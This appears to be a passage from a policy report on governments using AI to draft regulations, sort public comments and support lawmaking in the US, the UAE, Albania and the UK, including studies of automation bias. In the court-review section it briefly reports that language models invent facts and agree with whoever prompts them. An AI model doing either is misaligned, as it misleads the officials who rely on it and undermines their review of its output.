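The Department of Transportation went further and planned to have a general-purpose model draft new rules. ProPublica reported that more than 100 department employees attended a demonstration of Gemini, Google's language model, in December 2025. The presenter told them that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. He took a topic from the audience and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which goes into the Code of Federal Regulations.

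At a meeting in January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days to get from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA. He thought this was possible because Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write a draft. "We want good enough," he said, according to the meeting notes, and he spoke of "flooding the zone" with rules.

The department's four rules in GAO's sample took just over three years on average. If about half of that time came before the proposal, the 30-day target would cut that stage from about 18 months to one. The saving depends on what fills those 18 months. A model can summarise crash reports, search the case law and draft the cost estimates in an afternoon. But if the department first has to run tests, collect new data or settle a disagreement between its offices, the 20-minute draft has to wait until that work is done.

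The missing legal text is weak evidence against the plan, because the presenter gave the model a few keywords and apparently neither the statute nor the existing regulation, and models have improved a good deal since. Staff pointed out that mistakes in transport rules can injure people and that a good rule-writer knows both the subject and the law. Better drafts would not fully answer these objections. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people could check the drafts. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules.

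By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear", but two senior government technology officials doubted this, and one called it marketing. Other agencies have been more cautious. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* describes several that use or test AI mainly to sort public comments. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds rules to repeal and drafts the documents.

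The department's rule about its own rulemaking procedures suggests how long the later steps take. The department proposed the rule on 16 May 2025, allowed 30 days for comments, and published the final version on 27 April 2026, 346 days after the proposal (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). Much of that time passed before the Gemini demonstration, so this case does not test the plan. But a 20-minute first draft would not have shortened those 346 days, because the first draft was finished before the proposal.

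### The time left if drafting took no time

Even if AI did all the work on a major rule instantly, including answering every public comment, and no official hesitated, the rule would still take about 270 days. It would go through two White House reviews, which typically take about 75 days each. The public would have about 60 days to comment, a common period for important rules, and another 60 days would pass before the rule took effect.

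| | Two reviews | Comments | Delay before effect | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual periods | 150 | 60 | 60 | 270 |
| Reviews of 28 days | 56 | 60 | 60 | 176 |
| Reviews of 14 days | 28 | 60 | 60 | 148 |
| "Good cause" exemption, one 14-day review | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

How much time AI could save depends on how long the rule would otherwise take. A 270-day process would be more than five times as fast as GAO's four-year average, and it would save about a quarter of the time on a typical one-year repeal. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that nobody needs time to think or argue.

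The second and third rows of the table come from a White House memo of October 2025. Its author, acting OIRA head Jeffrey Clark, complained of the "ossification" of the regulatory process, according to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). According to Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025), reviews of repeals and other deregulatory actions with a factual record should now take no more than 28 days, and reviews of rules that an agency considers "facially unlawful" no more than 14. If OIRA keeps to these limits, the process becomes 94 or 122 days shorter, with or without AI.

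Agencies do not always observe the 60-day delay. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that 119 of the 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025 allowed less than 60 days without claiming an exception, and 43 of those allowed less than 30. This happens partly because the count starts only once the Federal Register has published the rule and both houses of Congress have received it, and both houses require paper copies. The Department of Energy sometimes allows 75 days to be safe. Health officials told GAO that long, complex rules can take weeks to process for publication, so AI could add to this wait if it made rules longer.

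The last row of the table uses the "good cause" exemption. An agency may skip the proposal and comment period, and put the rule into effect early, if it finds that the normal procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Without a proposal there is only one review. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 and examined 128 that agencies had issued without a proposal. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. Fifty-five of the 128 were responses to the pandemic, and outside the pandemic years agencies issued only two to ten such rules a year. Agencies could therefore act within weeks in an emergency long before they had AI.

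The Trump administration wants to use the exemption for ordinary repeals. Clark's memo also encouraged agencies to skip public comment on these, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, argues in *The deregulation machine hits bureaucratic resistance* that if agencies can skip procedure to add rules, they should be able to skip it to remove them. But the institute found in autumn 2025 that few agencies had skipped procedure to repeal rules and that the quick reversals the White House wanted had not happened.

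The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016) states that an agency must go through notice and comment to repeal a final rule. Silver adds that whether a rule is unlawful is a matter of judgement, which public comment should test. In *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) describe three ways the administration has restricted public comment: using exemptions, asking courts to intervene and working with Congress. They see legal risks in these tactics.

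The government can change every period in the table without AI. A president can shorten the reviews by memo, an agency can often choose a shorter comment period, and Congress can amend the 60-day delay. AI may still make a shorter review more attractive, because it could help OIRA's staff read a long draft in less time. It would do less to shorten disagreements between the White House and the agency over the text.

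### Whether a fast rule survives in court

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". To meet this standard, an agency has to show that it examined the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence supports its choice. In the 1983 *State Farm* case, the Supreme Court said an agency fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives reasons that contradict the evidence or are implausible. In that case, the Transportation Department had repealed a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags without considering whether to require airbags alone.

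Ascher and Lewis, of the legal group Governing for Impact, argue that a rule would probably fail this test if a model wrote it and officials barely read it. Language models sometimes invent facts and tend to agree with whoever is prompting them, so they can make the mistakes the Court listed. Courts already require an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain and defend its assumptions, and Ascher and Lewis think an agency should also have to explain how it chose, prompted and checked a language model. They also interpret the law as requiring officials to deliberate themselves. DOGE's plan gave a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written proposal.

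The two authors call their analysis provisional, and *State Farm* does not forbid a machine from writing the draft. The test concerns the reasons and the evidence, and AI could improve both. A model asked to list every alternative to a repeal would very likely have included the airbags-only option that the department overlooked. Supporters of deregulation also see risks. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* praises AI as a way to find duplicate or unlawful rules. It also warns that agencies are usually stuck with the reasoning they publish, so a court might strike down a rule over a small, easily corrected mistake.

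*Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Carrigan and Mills, 2019) examines economically significant rules that agencies proposed over four years, and records the jobs of the people listed as contacts for each rule. Agencies that closely involved more kinds of staff finished their rules sooner, but rules finished faster also appeared more likely to lose when challenged in court.

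This correlation comes from rules that people wrote, and it has several possible explanations. If hurried staff miss comments and make errors, AI checks could remove part of the penalty for speed. If a fast process leaves too little time to consider objections, faster drafting would make the problem worse. Politically urgent rules may also be written quickly and be legally weak from the start. In each case, an agency that loses in court may have to start over and lose the months it saved.

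A court has already ruled on decisions that officials left largely to a chatbot, though these concerned grants rather than regulations. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reports that DOGE staff gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. They then cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 the court held the cancellations unconstitutional. The government had argued that the chatbot's answers were only context, but the court treated them as the government's own reasons, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. By the same reasoning, an agency probably could not disown an AI-written preamble that it published with a regulation.

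The grant case reached that point because the lawsuit revealed the prompts, but opponents of a regulation may never learn that there was a prompt. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University who used to work at OIRA, makes this argument in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Agencies do not acknowledge using AI on particular rules, and readers cannot reliably detect AI-written text. Courts also presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. People who want to challenge rules because a machine made the decisions therefore cannot know which rules to challenge.

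Attempts to learn how agencies use AI in rulemaking have met resistance. HUD withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE used AI to pick regulations to change, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) reports that a student advocacy group sued the Education Department in October 2025 to make it disclose its use of AI in rulemaking. As long as agencies keep this use secret, outsiders cannot count how many AI-drafted rules are in force or tell whether a court has unknowingly upheld or struck one down.

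### Whether officials can check what a model writes

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, who works on law and AI at Oxford University, argues that AI could let agencies be both capable and accountable if the law changed with it. He thinks that under administrative law, holding agencies to account has long made them less capable. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each model, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. The law would specify which changes to a model require a new procedure, and courts would defer to agencies that evaluate their tools in a way outsiders can audit.

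Caputo's main concern is accountability, but his proposal could also speed up rulemaking. If a court accepted a good audit of the model as evidence of care, officials might not have to show that they had considered every page themselves, and human review would delay fewer rules.

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher 2026) compares models to diligent junior staff, who can survey research, argue the other side and find weak points in a draft. Ascher thinks that agencies should use no more AI-written text than their staff can properly evaluate, so human review would set the pace. He also thinks they should avoid AI where checking the answer takes as much effort as producing it. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a rule fits one court decision, but confirming that it fits every relevant decision is much harder.

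Skerry, writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, thinks that checking a model's work would usually take longer than having experts assemble the record in the first place, because someone would have to verify each source and look for what the model had left out. Neither she nor Ascher measures this, and the answer probably varies by task. It takes little time to see whether a citation is real, but an omission is easy to miss, even in a text that people wrote. Better models would make fewer errors, but officials would still need a way to know that errors had become rare, which Caputo's audits are meant to provide.

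Silver's doubts would remain even if every draft were accurate. He wants agencies to use AI for sorting comments and for the largely formulaic report on small businesses that the CFPB must prepare before some proposals. He does not think it can replace officials' unwritten knowledge or the work, much of it bargaining, that happens when staff argue with their leaders over the options and when affected companies and groups speak for themselves in meetings.

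An agency head can cut the bargaining short by deciding alone, and Silver expects more agency heads to do so. He saw the pressure for quick results grow at the CFPB under the previous administration, after a 2020 Supreme Court decision let the president dismiss the bureau's director at will. He thinks leaders who no longer need agreement between the parties, and who work to a political timetable, will be tempted to use AI to rush rules through, whichever party is in power.

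## The United Arab Emirates' use of AI in lawmaking and in the cabinet

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven Gulf monarchies whose rulers can pass laws with the agreement of few other people. Its government has unusually ambitious plans for AI in lawmaking and has said how much time it hopes to save. An American agency that drafts a rule in minutes must still take public comments and prepare for lawsuits. Emirati procedure has fewer such steps, so if faster work can greatly shorten lawmaking anywhere, it should do so in the UAE.

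### The programmes, April 2025 to November 2026

On 14 April 2025 the UAE cabinet, chaired by the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system for making laws. According to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system will "accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent" by reducing the time and effort of research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. In May the General Secretariat of the Cabinet, which runs the new office, told more than 120 officials that the legislative cycle could shrink from months to weeks, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). Besides speed, it also gave the reason that the country had so many regulations, some of them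 redundant or overlapping, that officials struggled to keep track of them.

The General Secretariat published a white paper on the system, written with the consultancy PwC and Presight, an AI company in the Emirati group G42, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. One of the paper's principles puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law", according to *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Another keeps people as the decision-makers at every critical point. Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister who heads the General Secretariat, said in Davos that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human".

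The government kept its speed target, and PwC's *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* still promises "faster policy cycles". Speed is partly compatible with checking bills against existing law. A drafter who learns in the first week that a bill contradicts an existing law can avoid an amendment later. But checking every bill against every law will turn up more conflicts, and people will need time to settle them.

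In September 2026 the cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Adviser, a set of 32 AI assistants for ministers. According to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026), the assistants analyse policies and legislation, assess likely effects, review practice abroad, make recommendations and follow up on cabinet decisions. They prepare decisions that ministers then make. They could mainly save work and waiting time, since a minister who used to wait weeks for a department's assessment might get one the same day.

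The broadest programme covers ordinary administration. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced that within two years the government would move half of its sectors, services and processes to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The cabinet approved the strategy on 25 November, together with FedAI, a shared platform that gives government bodies access to AI models and tools. According to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), the government wants to train 80,000 federal employees and to cut the time taken by operations and strategy development by at least half. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that August on using agents for strategy, foresight and policy, so the programme also reaches the early stages of policymaking.

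The government is considering delegating small administrative decisions to AI. Al Hammadi gave the example of a trade licence that an AI agent processes and issues. She said the applicant must still be treated fairly, know who is responsible and be able to object to a wrong or biased decision. Most of the time it takes to get a licence is spent on processing and waiting in a queue, so halving it seems plausible. Oversight may be harder. MBRSG's *Human-in-the-Loop for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy brief from a government school in Dubai, warns that people are becoming less able to manage or interfere with the decisions AI makes on its own.

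### How the lawmaking system is meant to work

The system starts from a database that links federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services. The white paper calls this a "unified regulatory digital twin", a live copy of the country's whole body of regulation. Officials could use it to find out which laws apply to a situation, or how a planned law would interact with existing ones.

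AI would then search the database for gaps and contradictions, and watch for relevant changes in other countries' laws. When it found something, it would propose an amendment, simulate its effect on the economy and society, and draft the text. Specialists would review the draft, and legislators would approve and issue the law. The system would then measure the law's effects from government data and court cases, and suggest further changes. The General Secretariat also wants to connect the system directly to government databases so that it can enforce some rules automatically.

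Suppose that heat injuries among delivery riders rise one summer. The system might detect this in hospital data, find that one emirate requires midday breaks and another does not, and give officials a draft of a common rule before anyone complained. The government could then take up the question earlier, which is a real gain, but this would not shorten the decision cycle, which begins only when the government takes up the question. The system could shorten the cycle itself by reducing the work time that follows, which is spent on drafting, impact assessment and legal checks.

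In November 2026 Al Hammadi said the government was still developing the system and hoped to open it to federal and local bodies, legislators and lawyers in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). She still described the 70 per cent as a target. The government has not yet named a law that the system drafted or changed, and it has published no measurements of how long laws took with or without it.

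### Who must agree to a federal law

The cabinet prepares a bill and sends it to the Federal National Council, which has 40 members, half elected and half appointed. The Council can pass, amend or reject the bill. If it rejects the bill or makes changes the president does not accept, the president can still enact the bill once the Supreme Council has ratified it, according to the UAE Government's *Issuing federal laws and decrees*.

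The Supreme Council consists of the seven emirates' rulers. Five of them must agree, and Clyde & Co's *An overview of legislative procedures in the GCC* (2022) notes that the majority must include the rulers of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so only those two can each block a law alone. The ruler of Abu Dhabi is also the president, who signs laws, and the ruler of Dubai is also the prime minister, whose cabinet writes them. In the EU, by contrast, the Parliament and a qualified majority of the 27 governments must accept the same text.

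After the president signs, the government must publish the law in the official gazette within two weeks. The law takes effect a month after publication unless it sets an earlier or later date. By default, these periods add up to about 44 days at most.

When the Supreme Council is not in session, the president and the cabinet can also make law faster by issuing an urgent law as a decree, which goes to the Supreme Council within a week for approval or rejection. The government uses decrees for much more than emergencies. Emirates7 reports that a recent decree introduced a new personal status law, which governs family matters. The Law Reporters' *UAE's 2025 Legislative Drive* describes a 2025 decree that overhauled the rules for the central bank and the financial sector.

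Emirati law has sometimes been slow despite the country's few veto players. Around 2012, members of the Federal National Council complained that laws could take up to five years to come into effect after adoption. According to The National's *FNC sets deadlines for new laws*, the main cause was that ministries had not written the detailed regulations. The finance ministry had still not issued the regulations for a 1985 law on Islamic banks. Members began adding deadlines to bills. They wanted a six-month deadline for a law on certifying precious metals, but the head of the standards authority insisted on more time, and they gave him a year.

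The precious metals regulations were delayed because the authority needed staff to write them, not because anyone with a veto was blocking them. One member who supported the longer deadline said the task involved a lot of work. AI could help a great deal with delays like these, but any count of lawmaking time that stops when the president signs leaves them out.

### Testing the 70 per cent claim

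To cut a decision's time by 70 per cent, AI must affect at least 70 per cent of it, even if it makes that part instant. This follows from the speed-up formula in the first section. Setting the new time to 0.3 of the old one gives

(1 − p) + p/s = 0.3, so p = 0.7 / (1 − 1/s)

where p is the share of the time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. The government's wording could also mean that lawmaking becomes 1.7 times as fast, which would cut the time by only 41 per cent.

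| Speed-up of the affected steps | Share needed for a 70% cut in time | Share needed to be 1.7 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 88% | 51% |
| 10 times | 78% | 46% |
| 100 times | 71% | 42% |
| Instant | 70% | 41% |

Cutting the hypothetical 400-day decision in the first section by 70 per cent would mean eliminating all the time spent working, queuing and bargaining, which no drafting tool could do.

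AI could speed up lawmaking more in a country with little bargaining and short waiting periods. Suppose an Emirati law also takes 400 days, but with 250 days of work, 80 in the queue for busy ministers and officials, 45 of required waiting and 25 of bargaining. These figures are invented, because the government publishes no such breakdown. If AI made the work ten times faster and changed nothing else, the law would take 175 days, or 56 per cent less time. If AI also cleared the queue ten times faster, the law would take 103 days, or 74 per cent less. On these figures, the target is possible, but only if AI shortens the queue as well as the work.

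The 70 per cent target is harder to reach for laws that already pass quickly, because required waiting takes up a larger share of their time. A law that now needs 180 days would have to be finished in 54. If publication and the month's delay before the law takes effect use the full 44 days, the cabinet, the Federal National Council, the Supreme Council and the specialists checking the AI's draft would have ten days between them. For a law that now takes a year, they would have about 65. The government could save time by setting an earlier starting date, but that doesn't require AI.

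"Up to 70 percent" is also a weaker target than an average of 70 percent. The government could meet it by having the system draft a minor amendment to one law overnight, even if a new tax code took as long as before.

### Whether the speed comes from AI or from having few veto players

The government's account suggests that the UAE did not need AI to make laws quickly. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) describes the largest legislative reform in the country's history, which updated 90 per cent of federal legislation. Al Hammadi presented the reform as groundwork for the AI system, which the government was still developing. Officials may have used ordinary AI tools, but the reform depended mainly on the rulers wanting it and having few people to persuade.

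Still, having few veto players could make AI more useful. When two rulers can settle most disputes by agreeing, bargaining takes up less of the time needed to make a law, so the same drafting tool saves a larger share of the total. Any time savings in the UAE would therefore be weak evidence of how much time a parliament with many veto players could save.

Some bargaining is surely hidden, because ministries, emirates and large companies can argue over a bill before the cabinet sees it. A count of formal vetoes leaves out those talks, and if they take months, the 70 per cent target is harder to reach than it looks from the constitution alone. The EU's slower procedure also gives opponents a chance to be heard, which can affect whether people accept a law as binding.

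The government could settle part of this by publishing the dates on which it started, drafted and issued comparable laws before and after 2027. Decrees would make a useful comparison because their procedure is already very short. If they also became much faster, the time saved would have to come from preparation. The delay in writing detailed regulations would be an even better measure, because that step is mostly work rather than procedure.

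### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

Albania has given an AI system a higher title than the UAE has, but fewer duties so far. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as the minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant on the government's services website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders from the ministries and make the tenders free of corruption. The president's decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella.

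Fourteen months later, Rama said that the government was ready to start building the electronic procurement system in which Diella would work. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account of his speech, Diella would oversee how technical specifications are written, price limits are set and bids are evaluated, but humans will still make the decisions. That is much less than Rama promised in 2025. Diella still has its title, and it presented the reform in a video message, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports. Rama has also announced a second assistant called Gjoni.

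The new system could save companies time. Rama said they would no longer have to collect certificates for each bid, because Diella would fetch the information from more than 40 public registers. But the EU directives that Albania has adopted into its law give bidders minimum periods to prepare offers, which faster paperwork does not shorten. Albania, like the UAE, has published no measured time savings.

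Rama also pointed to a fall in contracts negotiated without prior publication, and so without competition, from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. Most of that fall must have come from changes in law and practice before Diella had any role in tenders.

*Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. The journalism network OCCRP reported that the agency that built Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders and links to a criminal group, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*. The investigation does not prove wrongdoing, but whoever configures Diella could influence which bids it rates highly. The honesty of the people who build and run it would therefore matter even if nobody could bribe the software.

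## Reading what AI writes: public comments, long bills and the limits of human review

American and Emirati officials both promise that people will check what AI systems write, so the time AI can save depends on how fast people read and how reliably they notice mistakes. Public consultations offer some of the best evidence on this, because they bring in more text than officials can comfortably read. Some campaigners now use AI to write comments, and governments use it to sort them.

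### AI-written comments

Fake comments are older than language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 25 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a rule against internet providers favouring some websites over others. A presentation by the State of Oklahoma classes 18 million of them as duplicates or fakes, and the senders had used the names of over 9 million people. Staff can group identical messages, read one and count the rest, but this doesn't work if a language model words every message differently.

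In June 2025 Southern California's air pollution authority was about to vote on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters, after nearly two years of preparation. The authority usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, but more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy tools, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The authority's security team asked a small sample of the senders whether they had really sent the messages. Five people replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. The board rejected the fees by seven votes to five. State lawmakers later asked California's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica, 2026).

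It is unclear how CiviClick used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many of the messages were fake. The board also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalty on gas appliances, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting objected to the cost. Still, insiders at the authority thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote.

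Mass emails like these take time to read even when they change nobody's mind. Adults silently read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so if the 20,000 emails averaged 150 words, one person would need about 210 hours to read them, or 35 days at six hours a day. A federal agency has to answer the significant points in comments, though it does not have to treat comments as votes. The 20,000 emails may contain only a few significant points, but a person or a program still has to find them.

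### Software that sorts comments

*Increasing Efficiency in Rule Making with Natural Language Processing* reports that sorting the comments on one Medicare rule by hand took more than 1,000 hours, before anyone began to answer them.

The British government has published the most detailed tests of an AI replacement. Its tool, Consult, reads the responses to each question and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns one or more of the themes to every response. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, covers a consultation on disability benefits. For the evaluation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses with Consult's themes already ticked, and changed the ticks if they disagreed.

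The team scored agreement with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (P), the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted, with recall (R), the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool had found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If Consult picks theme A and the reviewer picks A and C, Consult's precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67. Consult's F1 score averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers compared with each other averaged 0.710. The team concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process.

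That comparison favours the tool. Reviewers could see Consult's answer on the screen but not each other's, so a reviewer who clicked through without reading would agree with Consult perfectly. They were not all clicking through, since they changed Consult's answer for 27 per cent of the responses. The typical check took 19 seconds, and the responses that took between 10 and 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which a person can read in about eight seconds. But the test cannot show what the reviewers would have ticked on a blank form. They added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult more often missed a theme than added a wrong one.

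Officials also used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost about £240, and that experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. That is 1.6 seconds of checking per response. At 19 seconds each, the experts could have checked about 4,200 responses, or 8 per cent of the total. The same announcement reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. These percentages are hard to compare because Consult had two chances to match and each group had one.

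The UK government hopes to save 75,000 days of staff time a year. Spread over the roughly 600 consultations it runs annually, that is 125 days each, or five weeks for a team of five, so policy staff could start on their recommendations about a month sooner. The saving depends on people not reading everything, and the government has announced that it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response.

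American agencies are less open about accuracy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a tool that groups similar comments. *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*, an entry in the list of AI systems kept by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), states that staff still read every comment afterwards, which the department believes the law requires. Another CDC tool uses generative AI to judge whether a comment supports or opposes a rule. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* says "Documentation is missing or not available" under evaluation data. The Transportation Department also uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

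Independent research suggests that AI models find it easier to judge whether a comment supports or opposes a rule than to describe its arguments. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, ran four language models on 1,260 comments about a rule on what food shops must stock to accept food stamps. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models matched the human judgement of support or opposition 93 to 96 per cent of the time. But they described the arguments very differently. GPT-5.4 divided the comments into 237 themes on average and Mistral Medium into 137. Officials would therefore get a different picture of the debate depending on which model summarised the comments.

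When the researchers made the models choose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had written, most of this disagreement disappeared. They think the fixed list hid the disagreement rather than resolving it. Consult also uses a fixed list, and it had no way to mark a response as making a point that no theme covered. In the disability test, reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of responses, about 3,200, as making such a point.

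### Lawsuits over undisclosed use

Congress requires agencies to list their uses of AI, but people who want to know how an agency handled the comments on one rule have to ask. In July 2025 the legal group Student Defense asked the US Education Department whether it was using AI to analyse public comments, which systems it used and who supplied them. The department did not reply, and the group sued on 2 October, according to Student Defense (2025). It sued again in June 2026 over five more requests, two of them about rulemaking. The law gives agencies 20 working days to respond, and Student Defense (2026) said it had waited about three months without a reply. Another group, Democracy Forward, sued the housing department (HUD) and the State Department for records that include the repeals AI proposed at HUD.

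These cases show that agencies are slow to release records, but not that the Education Department used AI to read the comments it received. The first complaint relies on reports that agencies may be doing so.

In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher recommends submitting a comment that asks whether the agency used AI on the rule, with what prompts, and how staff checked the output. Anyone can do this, and it is cheaper than a lawsuit. The agency probably has to give a reasoned answer if the comment makes a legal case for disclosure. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida considers the prompts most important, because an official could instruct a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". The model's replies might look more thorough than a person's, whereas an employee given the same order might start to have doubts while writing.

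### How long reading takes

Suppose a government uses AI to write 300 drafts of 40,000 words each, or 12 million words in total. At 238 words a minute, reading them once takes about 840 hours, or 14 working days for ten people reading six hours a day.

| Text | Words | Hours for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 40,000 | 2.8 |
| 300 drafts | 12,000,000 | 840 |
| A 400-word summary of each of the 300 drafts | 120,000 | 8.4 |
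| A 940-page bill | about 170,000 | 12 |

Fourteen days is short compared with the year or more that a regulation often takes, so a government could read everything and still move much faster than it does now, though not at machine speed. If the system produced 300 new drafts every week, the government would need 28 full-time readers to keep the queue from growing indefinitely.

Checking the sources takes longer than reading the drafts. If each draft cites 100 sources and a reviewer needs ten minutes to open each one and see whether it supports the text, checking adds 5,000 hours. The same ten people would then need about 97 working days in all. Both assumptions are guesses, and an experienced lawyer would skip the familiar citations, but checking would have to be very fast to take less time than the reading.

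Legislators already have too little time to read some long bills written by people. Late on 27 June 2025, US Senate leaders released the 940-page text of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax cuts and spending changes. The Senate voted to take it up the next evening and passed it on 1 July, and the House passed it on 3 July. At about 180 words to a page, the bill takes 12 hours to read. Senators therefore had roughly one day to do two days' reading before their first vote, and members of the House had about two days after the Senate finished. Opponents in the Senate made the clerks read the whole text aloud, which took almost 16 hours.

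Few members would read such a bill from start to finish anyway. Their staff divide it up, and much of this one had been public for weeks in earlier versions. The text is also largely instructions to change words in other laws, so it makes little sense without those laws alongside. AI could help a good deal by showing what changed overnight and writing out each existing law as amended, so that members could spend the 12 hours on the parts that matter. But the people who draft bills could also use AI to write longer ones.

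### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

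| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. A more accurate system would mislead doctors less often, but it would also give them more reason to trust it, so they might be even less likely to catch its mistakes.

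*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct wrong figures, rather than just flag them, accepted more of them. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of success, with sceptics catching more errors than people who liked AI. HUD's repeal procedure also made agreeing less work than disagreeing, since only staff who disagreed with the software had to explain why.

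People also judge a text by who they think wrote it. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked experts to edit scientific abstracts, and how much the experts changed depended more on their beliefs about the author than on the quality of the writing. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers deliberately wrong grades, each labelled as given by either an AI or another teacher. About 1,300 teachers took part, and when the grade was too harsh, the AI label made the resulting unfairness 22 per cent larger, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference, so automation bias varies with the kind of error.

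The tasks in all these experiments were short, and most had a right answer. A 40,000-word draft is probably harder to check, because a reviewer has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong.

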